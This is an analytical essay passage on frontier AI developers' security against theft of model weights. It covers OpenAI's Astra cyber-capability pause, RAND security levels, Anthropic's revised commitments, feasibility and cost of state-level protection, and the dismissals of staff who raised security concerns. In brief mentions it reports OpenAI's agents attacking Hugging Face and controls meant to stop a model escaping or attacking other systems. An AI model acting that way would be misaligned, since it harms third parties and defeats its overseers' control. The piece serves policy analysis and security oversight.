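On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter controls for such models, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, isolated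 test environments and more monitoring. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant amount of other work remained paused. OpenAI attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to an earlier incident that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but not Astra.

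On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical and described the safeguards this required. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that Astra was out by 4 September, about a month after the pause.

On a strict reading, OpenAI did not keep its promise to "halt further development". The promise makes no exception for work that meets new controls, and some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still putting those controls in place. OpenAI could answer that the promise applied only to models that had reached Critical, and that in August it had only been unable to rule this out for Astra. It could also answer that the halt was to last only until it had specified a standard. No outsider had to approve that standard,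 so OpenAI could have written one quickly. On 18 August it was still planning to revise the framework, which it had expected to do before it had such a model.

The framework therefore required less than the word "halt" suggests, but OpenAI still reported great expense and delays to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Accepting this for its next flagship model suggests that OpenAI believed the danger was real, but it also had commercial reasons. Another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have damaged its business, and announcing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises the model.

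Astra is weaker evidence about theft. Most of the new measures were meant to stop a model from getting out or attacking other systems, and OpenAI mentioned the protection of weights only briefly. Some of the barriers also protect against theft, but the security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 put OpenAI at or just below SL3. A state that stole Astra would get a model that, according to OpenAI, can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised stronger security for such a model, but never security that would stop a state from stealing it.

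### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Amazon

Google DeepMind has tied its promises to RAND's scale more directly. In August 2025, it said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous capabilities related to weapons and that it had put in place the SL2 security its Frontier Safety Framework recommended. Stein-Perlman found the claim entirely credible but considered SL2 too low, because criminals could steal and publish the weights. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of the time. DeepMind's plans went up to SL4, for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

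DeepMind had also been more cautious than Anthropic about promising to act alone. In 2025 it described its safeguards as "recommendations for the industry collectively" and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Anthropic reached a similar position in February 2026, but drew criticism because it gave up a stronger promise to do so. Critics who judge companies only by how far they retreat from their promises would reward those that promised little.

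xAI is an example of a company that claimed a lot and explained very little. It made its doubtful claim to be secure against non-state thieves in August 2025, when it said that Grok 4 had dangerous capabilities. On the same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of its chatbot's conversations. It had no published plan for stronger security in future, and no clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if rivals had weaker ones.

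Meta's first framework and Amazon's framework both date from February 2025, and neither committed the company to stopping a state from stealing its model weights. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold, and to protect it from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition let Meta decide that good security was too expensive. Amazon set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promised not to release a model that crossed one without appropriate safeguards.

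### What a weakened promise can mean

Critics say Anthropic changed its promise in May 2025 and February 2026 because it never took the danger seriously. Both changes fit that explanation, since such a company would make an impressive promise while it required little and drop it when it was about to require much more. But a cynical company could more easily have kept the promise and gone on finding that its models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's tests had become so subjective that few outsiders could have proved it wrong. Instead, Anthropic openly gave up the promise and took the criticism, and OpenAI announced that its own model had crossed a threshold. These choices are modest evidence against the critics' explanation.

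Realism would mean that the company still believed in the danger but had learned that it could not keep its promise. Karnofsky has stressed how much work ASL-3 took, and said that SL5 is not currently possible. If so, Anthropic was wrong in May 2025 to call its safeguards achievable, at least for ASL-4, which it had not yet defined. That would be a reason to trust its next promise less, but only weak evidence about whether its leaders fear their models, since frightened people often promise more than they can deliver.

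Anthropic's stated reason is competition, which is the easiest reason to test. A company held back only by its rivals should be pushing hard for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less than its own argument called for, though Amodei's call in June for a law on weight security partly closed that gap. Such a company should also be willing to make promises that would barely weaken its competitive position. Williams and Freund suggested a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to "resource" its research into stronger security but does not specify how much money or how many people it will commit.

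## Whether state-level protection is feasible

The critics' argument requires that strong protection is possible, because failing to do the impossible is not evidence of what a company's leaders believe. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5, the security level meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted both statements in February 2026, when it explained why it no longer promised to protect its models from states on its own.

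RAND's statement was only about SL5 as things stood in 2024, and RAND attached no such warning to SL4.

### What RAND ruled out

Nevo and colleagues thought that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers. Standard products and ordinary industry practice were not enough, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. For example, a developer would need a sealed device that holds a model's weights and releases only its answers. Banks keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules, which use a key without releasing it. A device for a model is much harder to build because a model is far larger than a key and needs far more computing.

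But RAND left anything that required novel research off its list of SL5 measures, so the missing measures only needed engineering. RAND estimated that building and installing them might take five years, and it was unsure whether anyone would start without being asked.

On RAND's five-year estimate, a developer that began when the report came out in 2024 would now be about halfway to SL5 and would finish in 2029, while one that began in 2026 would finish in 2031. A company can therefore truthfully say that SL5 is impossible today, even if part of the reason is that it didn't start earlier. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, was more hopeful than RAND's wording suggests. In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety because it takes no new fundamental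 science.

SL4, the level below, is a large undertaking, but a rich company could buy or build most of it. Besides isolating the weights and limiting outgoing data, the company would audit the source code of the hardware in its staff's devices, employ people who can find zero-days, and regularly try to steal its own weights. Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, was the least mature component in 2024. RAND's experts thought it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

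Anthropic recommends security of roughly SL4 to the whole industry for models that can automate AI research. RAND's remark about SL5 can't explain why Anthropic itself lacks that lower level.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has given a better reason, which is lack of time. He said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need state-level protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to provide it by then unless the company paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so tightly that the effect was much the same. On his account, a company can't provide that protection in time while developing AI at its present speed, so whether it is "infeasible" depends on whether one thinks the company could choose to slow down.

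### What the protection would cost

The draft SL5 standard shows most clearly what a developer would have to change. Thiergart and colleagues would let researchers work from an office in, say, San Francisco if the office met the same building rules as the data centre and an encrypted link joined the two. But neither site could connect to the outside world, so the company would have to carry in everything its researchers use. It would also have to hold new training data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it, because an attacker can plant examples that make a model misbehave.

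Screening the training data is itself a problem. GPT-4's training data reportedly exceeded 10 terabytes. If that were all plain text, one person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need over 12,000 years to finish, so human reviewers could only sample it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best automated methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They also don't know whether any encrypted long-distance link can be made secure against a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers connected in series.

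A developer's security also depends on its suppliers. At SL5, RAND wants software and hardware to come only from the company itself or from an extremely reliable source. AI developers don't make everything in their data centres, so they would have to persuade chipmakers and equipment firms to change their products before the designs were final. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans China stole even though the US government had strong reasons to protect them. The hackers got into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others.

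Developers could let fewer people access the weights. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of helping a foreign state, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is then about 3% with 30 people and about 63% with 1,000. Requiring two people to approve each copy would lower the risk in both cases, since a spy would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Better interfaces would also help by letting researchers study a model without being able to copy it.

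The experts disagreed just as sharply about limits on outgoing data, which Anthropic already uses and the SL5 draft relies on as a last line of defence. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and barely disrupted legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's heavy focus on these limits had mixed results.

Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate. Spending that much may not set a company back very far. The computing used for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year. If a company's computing grew at that rate but it could afford only two-thirds as much, it would reach any given scale about three months late.

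Slower research could cause a longer delay than the budget cut, because the lost time accumulates. If security rules made a company work 20% more slowly, it would lose 2.4 months every year, and after 15 months it would have lost the same three months as it did from the budget cut. Both figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true effect. But they suggest that companies can afford the money and that the daily friction is the more serious objection. A three-month delay also matters much more to a company whose rivals are three months behind than to one with no rivals.

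### Who is preparing, and what governments could add

A developer can prepare for SL5 without taking on all of these burdens now. It could start the slow work that the SL5 Task Force recommends while its researchers carry on much as before.

The task force includes AI developers and the suppliers they depend on, such as chip providers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its members write the standard, build proofs of concept and advise AI companies, aiming to protect those companies from state attacks by 2028, according to the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*. That is about a year earlier than RAND's estimate implied. However, the task force's draft standard does not resolve the hardest questions.

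It is an open question whether companies can protect model weights from states without government help. Ladish thought they could not. Testing whether a company can stop a state's best hackers requires attackers with similar skills, and ordinary security testers are not allowed to hire spies or break into suppliers. Employment law limits how closely a company can investigate job applicants, and a data centre may also need armed guards. But Ladish favoured a partnership over handing the problem to the government, because intelligence agencies have lost secrets of their own and many of the best defensive engineers work for technology companies.

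Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, has proposed how the government might contribute. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Washington think tank IFP, calls for a national programme of two to three years to secure American AI systems. The White House would coordinate the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several other bodies.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* that the NSA now oversees models that companies have not yet released, which Axios likened to secret regulation, and that officials have turned down or withdrawn several models. Officials who block a model's release presumably consider it dangerous, so they have a reason to care who else can get it. It is not public whether they also help the companies guard the weights. If they don't, the government is partly responsible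 for the companies' failure to reach SL5, since RAND did not expect them to reach it alone.

### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Some sceptics think all this effort would fail. To run a model, a chip has to hold its weights in usable form, and somebody has to maintain that chip. A state with years to spend needs to find only one mistake. On this view, even RAND's full list would not give a developer an 80% chance of protecting a model for two years from a government that had made it one of its top priorities, and the only reliable protection would be not to create the model.

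Past breaches give the sceptics some support. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Ladish adds the US government's personnel office, from which Chinese hackers took 22 million records, including the personal details people disclose to get a security clearance. He thinks advanced states can break into almost any target.

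He also thinks that doing so is expensive, so states have to choose their targets. Strong security is worth having even if it sometimes fails, because it reduces the number of governments that can succeed and the number of times they can afford to try. Delay has value too. If better models make a stolen one outdated within about a year, keeping thieves out for 18 months saves most of its commercial and strategic value. (It does much less about a model that can help make a pathogen.)

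Weights may also be easier to protect than the secrets in these examples. A thief can take a personnel record or a hacking tool quickly, but a hardware cap on outgoing data could make copying a frontier model take years. No state is known to have tested such a system, so this defence is promising but unproven.

Extreme pessimism about security is a poor excuse when we judge leaders' beliefs. If a leader thinks that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe and that nobody can stop a state from stealing it, the obvious conclusion is that the company shouldn't build the model. A leader who builds it anyway needs a further reason. Anthropic's stated reason is that somebody else would build it.

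### The collective action argument

Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It thought stronger safeguards might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops to secure itself, less careful companies take the lead and set the pace for everyone. It had hoped that dangerous test results would persuade governments to make all developers act together. But the results were ambiguous and American politics turned against regulation, which left Anthropic with requirements that it could not meet alone. It could have formally kept its promise by defining the next security level to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

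Karnofsky defended the decision by arguing that if Anthropic paused by itself, it would look deluded and alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He thought a call for restraint was more convincing from a company that was winning. He said a pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he could not define them well enough to commit to pausing in advance.

He also rejected the common comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. In his view, some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause simply as an opportunity. If he is right, a good example will not move them and only binding rules will. (Karnofsky is not a neutral judge. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.)

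The argument is plausible for the most expensive measures, but a leader who believed the warnings would still have other options.

Developers have options between continuing at current speed and pausing for several years, the two choices Karnofsky considers. OpenAI partially paused over Astra in August 2026, but released the model within about a month and remained one of the leading developers. This shows that a developer can slow down on its own and stay competitive. It doesn't refute Karnofsky, because a few weeks is far too short to build SL4.

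Critics of Anthropic's new policy said that a company forced by circumstances to drop safeguards should say so as loudly as it could. In September 2026, Amodei came much closer to doing this. He called for slower progress at the frontier, coordinated by democracies, and for antitrust protection so that companies could agree to slow down together, as Parekh recounts in *AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for slower research a few days earlier, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP.

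Such appeals carry risks for a developer when powerful partners object. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips the developers need, responded to Amodei's call by urging the industry to run as fast as it could. Anthropic was also about to file for a stock market listing, and a call for slower progress might worry investors. These risks make the appeal better evidence of sincerity than a general warning would be. It is weaker evidence on security, because although Anthropic says that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, the step it promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That access is valuable for other reasons, but unless the company keeps the evaluators well away from the weights, it adds to the number of insiders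 the company has to watch.

Not training the model is the option that requires a developer to give up the most, and it helps only if nobody else soon trains an equally dangerous one. A developer that trails its competitors can reasonably doubt that its restraint would change much. That excuse is weaker for a company at the frontier, because its next model would be something nobody could have stolen before.

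The deeper problem with the collective action argument is its assumption that rivals do their own research. Speed preserves a lead over such rivals, but perhaps not over one that steals each new model soon after the developer finishes it. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep up with other American companies, but a much weaker reason to leave models open to theft by states. Critics also dispute the idea that Anthropic is the careful company, arguing that a company that drops its precautions to keep up is no longer careful.

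### Whether strong security could make things worse

A leader might also sincerely fear AI but have doubts about strong security itself. The best-known objection is that it would speed up an arms race by making winning more valuable and losing more painful.

Suppose two countries are racing to build an AI model. With perfect security, the winner gains 100 units of power and the loser loses 100. If the loser can steal the model within weeks, the winner gains only 10 and the loser loses only 10. A project that raises a country's chance of winning by five percentage points is worth 10 units with perfect security (5% of the 200-unit difference between winning and losing), but only 1 unit if the model can be stolen. Perfect security would therefore make the same gain in speed worth ten times as much to both countries.

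The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out ways that theft also encourages a race. A country may hesitate to join an agreement to slow down if the other side can steal whatever it has built. Theft also puts the model in the hands of whoever is most willing to steal, and Ladish doubts that such a group would use it very carefully. It is hard to know which effect would be larger. The argument can't be Anthropic's reason for weak protection, because Anthropic says it wants security to improve.

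Ladish supports strong security, but he worries that if companies need heavy government involvement to reach SL5, the government could end up with near-exclusive control of an extremely powerful technology. A company leader who feared this as much as theft might hesitate to pursue SL5, but this fear would be a strange reason to skip measures that the company can introduce by itself.

Karnofsky raises the more practical question of whether weight security is the best use of a security team. Time spent defending one file from an intelligence service cannot go to broader protection against many lesser threats. This is a fair point, but in making it he also concedes that theft by states is not the top priority.

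### The cheaper measures

A company that takes theft seriously but cannot reach SL5 should still have the protections that were available years ago, whereas one that doesn't take it seriously might lack even those. Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger pointed to a gap between what the developers say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity.

In 2024 Nevo and colleagues listed several urgent measures that frontier developers had not fully introduced. They thought a company could complete most of them within about a year if it made them a priority, which would have been by the middle of 2025. This is what OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have done about five of them:

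| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fewer copies of the weights, all on controlled systems | Separate, monitored network; copies spreading to more computing providers | Stronger protection and encryption for its most dangerous models; number of copies unknown |
| Give fewer people access | A second employee approves each request; total unknown | Access only as jobs require; total unknown |
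| Make it hard to copy weights while using them | Limits on outgoing data; rules against storing weights elsewhere | Some isolated systems; few details |
| Run an insider-threat programme | Partial monitoring; people who can reach weight systems fall outside its security standard | Fingerprint scanners; reported hires from the CIA |
| Have outsiders attack the defences | Bug bounty; a three-week METR test of its monitoring of AI agents | Bug-hunting programme |

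Outsiders know less about the other developers. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it had SL2 protection for one of its models, and Meta and xAI have published little that would show how well they protect their weights.

Neither company has ignored the list. Ladish recalls that Anthropic's security team had two part-time people in 2022, and by early 2024 it had a few dozen, with plans to double. Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, also has hundreds of participants. A company indifferent to theft would probably not go this far, but one that only wanted to protect a valuable product might.

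The outside testing has limits. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that red-teamers recently got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recalls that a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's messages in 2023. It is better to learn of such weaknesses from friendly testers, and getting into a company's messages is not the same as stealing its weights. But RAND recommended tests that realistically simulate the attackers a company fears. For state-level protection, that means a long, well-funded attempt to steal the weights, and neither company has published the results of such a test.

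Insider protection is Anthropic's weakest area. In February 2026, 21 months after RAND's report, the company still listed as a goal keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. In August its monitoring still did not cover every employee. Existing technology is enough for all of this, and RAND included an insider-threat programme at SL3, well below the level it called impossible.

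RAND's list began with a security plan based on a comprehensive view of the threats, and Anthropic fell short on this too. Finding out which outsiders can reach a model is among the least expensive precautions, but Anthropic later acknowledged, according to The Next Web, that its February Risk Report had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. In the April incident, Mythos Preview was exposed on those platforms for roughly two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

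Anthropic has increased the number of copies of its model weights for commercial reasons. Each additional cloud or computing provider lets it serve more customers but also gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights. Keeping fewer copies would be entirely feasible, but the company would earn less.

The companies lack SL5 because it is infeasible, and they may lack SL4 because they haven't had enough time. Neither reason explains why they haven't completed all of RAND's urgent measures, most of which RAND thought a company could finish within about a year. The missing measures tend to be ones that would reduce sales or get in the way of research. This pattern fits a leader who thinks theft is dangerous but gives preventing it lower priority than staying competitive, or one who doubts the danger and protects the weights only as property. It fits poorly with a leader who treats theft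 by a state as an urgent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 offers a better test, because stronger protection for it would cause the company's researchers some inconvenience but would not drive away customers. If Anthropic protects Model 2 much more strongly than the models it sells, that would be good evidence that the need to keep customers, rather than indifference, had limited its security. Anthropic did not say in its August report whether it does.

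## Staff who warned about security, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

When a company lacks a cheap precaution, outsiders usually can't tell whether its leaders decided against it or didn't know it was missing. Once an employee has warned managers in writing, they know about the problem, so their response is evidence of how much it worries them.

When an employee warns about a security weakness, whether the developer fixes it and how it treats the employee are both evidence of how much it fears theft. Fixing the weakness is better evidence, but the public mostly hears about the employee. The best-known case is Leopold Aschenbrenner's. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

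### The intrusion of 2023

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which reprints a *New York Times* report citing two unnamed people familiar with the incident. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) covered it.

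Executives told staff about the breach at a company meeting in April 2023. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), drawing on the same report, adds that they also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was acting alone, not spying for another country.

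These reasons would be enough for most software companies, but they are weaker for one that expected its research to matter to national security. An intelligence service can make its work look like an amateur's, and the FBI might have helped OpenAI tell the difference. Some employees worried at the time that China could steal the technology in the same way, and asked how seriously OpenAI took security.

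In the executives' defence, the hacker did not take a model, and few people thought the models of 2023 were dangerous. As late as June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told the *Times* that her company's latest technology would probably not be "hugely harmful" in someone else's hands, though it might help a bad actor later on. Leaders who held that view had little reason to treat the breach as an emergency. But design ideas carry over into later models, so the breach could matter more than the danger of the 2023 models suggests.

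### The memo and the dismissal

Aschenbrenner told his side at length in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend. Aschenbrenner said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly said it was helpful.

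A few weeks later there was a major security incident, and Aschenbrenner sent the memo to a couple of board members. He understood that the board then pressed the leadership about security. Within days, he said, it became clear that the leadership was very unhappy with him for going to the board, and human resources gave him an official warning. He said someone there told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

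The *Times* took the incident to be the intrusion into OpenAI's messages. That may be right, but Aschenbrenner did not specify the incident on the podcast, and according to a footnote to the transcript, an item once linked there was not the incident he meant. The dates also barely fit, since staff learned of the intrusion in April 2023 and OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, after only about a year at the company. If he meant something else, OpenAI had another major security incident that the public does not know about.

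Woo and Palazzolo first reported Aschenbrenner's dismissal in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person. OpenAI also fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, OpenAI had carried out an internal investigation, but it was unclear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

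Aschenbrenner says his "leak" was a document of ideas for the safety and security measures AGI would require, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He had taken out a reference to a future computing cluster, and outsiders could not open the document's link to internal slides. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He thought the line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for his team's work.

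He also said that a company lawyer interviewed him and asked about his views on AGI, how much security it would need, and whether his team was loyal to the company. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter calling for the return of Sam Altman, the chief executive, after the board fired him in November 2023. OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and he said he had forgotten. It also objected to him talking to outsiders about his view that AGI would become a government project.

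Aschenbrenner's most serious claim is that OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for the leak if he had not already received one over the memo. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the *Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished him for taking the memo to the board. If OpenAI objected to how he raised his concerns, it could still say, with some truth, that it did not fire him for having them.

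| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| A hacker copied design details from OpenAI's messages in 2023, and the company did not announce it | Reported from two unnamed people; not confirmed by OpenAI at the time |
| Aschenbrenner raised security concerns, including with the board | Agreed |
| He received a formal warning for doing so | His account only |
| OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a leak | Agreed |
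| The leak was a harmless planning document | His account only |
| The memo contributed to his dismissal | Disputed |

### How much the dismissal reveals

thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, thought Aschenbrenner's account sounded as if OpenAI treated any raising of concerns as a threat. If the account is accurate, that is a fair reading, but it concerns how OpenAI's leaders handled dissent more than what they thought about theft. Aschenbrenner says the leaders who read his memo mostly found it helpful, and that the trouble began when the board read it too. Managers who feared Chinese spies could still resent an employee who went over their heads. They would have been wrong to punish him for it, since a board can't supervise a company if staff aren't allowed to tell it about problems.

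Another part of the interview bears more directly on what the company's leaders believed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he raised security, he was told it was the company's top priority. But when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs, he said, the company did not prioritize it. If that was the usual pattern, the leaders knew about the problem, said that it mattered most and still declined to make modest improvements. This is close to what the critics would have to show, but it comes from one witness, who gave no examples that anyone could check.

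If OpenAI is right that it fired him only for the leak, the firing is what one would expect of a company that takes its secrets seriously. Aschenbrenner wants developers to be much stricter. In his essay on lab security in Situational Awareness, he argued that research secrets need protection even more urgently than weights. He estimated that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, though perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He wanted companies to divide up that knowledge and intensively monitor the people who held it, and one of his reasons for involving the government was its power to threaten leakers with prison. Under such rules, a company could easily fire an employee for sending a planning document to three outside researchers.

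Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. If so, the leak looks like a pretext for dismissing him, unless OpenAI also dismissed other people for similar disclosures. OpenAI has not published enough about its reasons for anyone to compare the cases.

Aschenbrenner's account has also become harder to assess since 2024. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into*, describes the hedge fund he launched alongside his essays. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, with bets on chip, infrastructure and power companies that stood to gain from AI. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. The fund gives him a reason to want investors to expect rapid progress in AI, but a much weaker reason to want them to think that OpenAI's security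 is poor.

Aschenbrenner also gave up close to $1 million in equity, which OpenAI had offered him if he signed an agreement when he left. He refused to sign because he wanted to be free to talk. He was soon raising money from wealthy backers, though, and may have missed the money less than most people would.

Goldman reports that several researchers recalled a holiday party at which Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard it. Both men deny it through spokespeople, and it was not the leak for which OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Even if the story is true and he was a hypocrite about secrecy, that would not show that he was wrong about OpenAI's defences. RAND's study, published the month after his dismissal, also listed basic protections that frontier developers had not fully introduced.

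### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In late May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical decisions across its projects. According to Fortune (2024), this followed the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of Aschenbrenner's old team. Leike had accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Altman sat on the committee, so it was a poor check on his priorities. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined both the committee and the board. His appointment is better evidence that OpenAI was concerned about spies. He knew what a capable intelligence service could do and, unlike Aschenbrenner, could warn the board without bypassing management.

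The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had also tightened access inside the company. It had restricted sensitive projects to approved staff, who could discuss them in shared offices only with colleagues on the same project, and had begun to block outside internet connections unless someone approved them. OpenAI introduced fingerprint scanners and isolated systems in the same period.

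Several of these measures resemble what Aschenbrenner had recommended, which suggests that his warnings were broadly right and that OpenAI could act on them without halting its work. His memo did not necessarily prompt the measures, however. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the *Times* in 2024 that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI may also have tightened security in 2025 mainly to protect its business. Its leaders clearly cared about preventing theft, but the changes did not bring the company clearly above SL3 by December 2026.

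### Other insiders

Others shared Aschenbrenner's concerns about security. Gladstone AI, a firm that studied AI risks for the US State Department, gathered accounts from staff at frontier developers for a report in early 2024. Many of the technical staff privately judged that their employers' security could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker. Because they were anonymous, they risked less by talking than Aschenbrenner did, but outsiders can't tell which companies they meant or how much each person knew about security. Gladstone was also arguing for strict government controls on AI, and these accounts helped its case.

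Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on Anthropic's security team, said publicly in the same year that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights. He also credited Anthropic with expanding that team, which makes it harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

In the autumn of 2026, in its latest dispute with staff, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information related to the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The dispute has less to do with theft than the accusation suggests. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him it was firing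 him over how he had communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026).

Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend the work of outside auditors in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* and urge OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They don't accuse the company of leaving its weights exposed. OpenAI's suspicion could be a sign of better security, since a description of its infrastructure might help a thief find the weights. But they write that the company was still making up its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Staff can't reliably protect information if they don't know what they may share.

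Wang's case provides a small piece of direct evidence about OpenAI's security. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported it within minutes. If this is accurate, OpenAI failed to take one of the simplest precautions against insiders, which is to remove access they no longer need. However, this access was to an executive's email, not to model weights.

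Cases like these also show how little protection the law gives to people who take warnings outside their company. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, who says that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to people within their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Aschenbrenner's memo to the board would fall on the protected side of that line, and his document for outside researchers would not. (Even internal warnings may go unprotected if they describe weak security that breaks no law.)

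Staff who speak up are not a representative sample, because those who think security is good have little reason to give interviews about it. Someone who has just lost a job may remember the employer's failings more vividly than its improvements. Such accounts also go out of date. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that Google DeepMind admitted to having only the most basic protection, but by August 2025 DeepMind said it had reached SL2 for one of its models. His testimony about OpenAI describes the company before April 2024, so it is much weaker evidence of the company's priorities in December 2026.

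In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protection, and many of them said they feared retaliation, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Korbak and colleagues believe the latest dismissals have made their former colleagues more afraid to speak. If they are right, a lack of new complaints from inside OpenAI would be weak evidence that its security had improved.

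## Employees accused of stealing AI trade secrets

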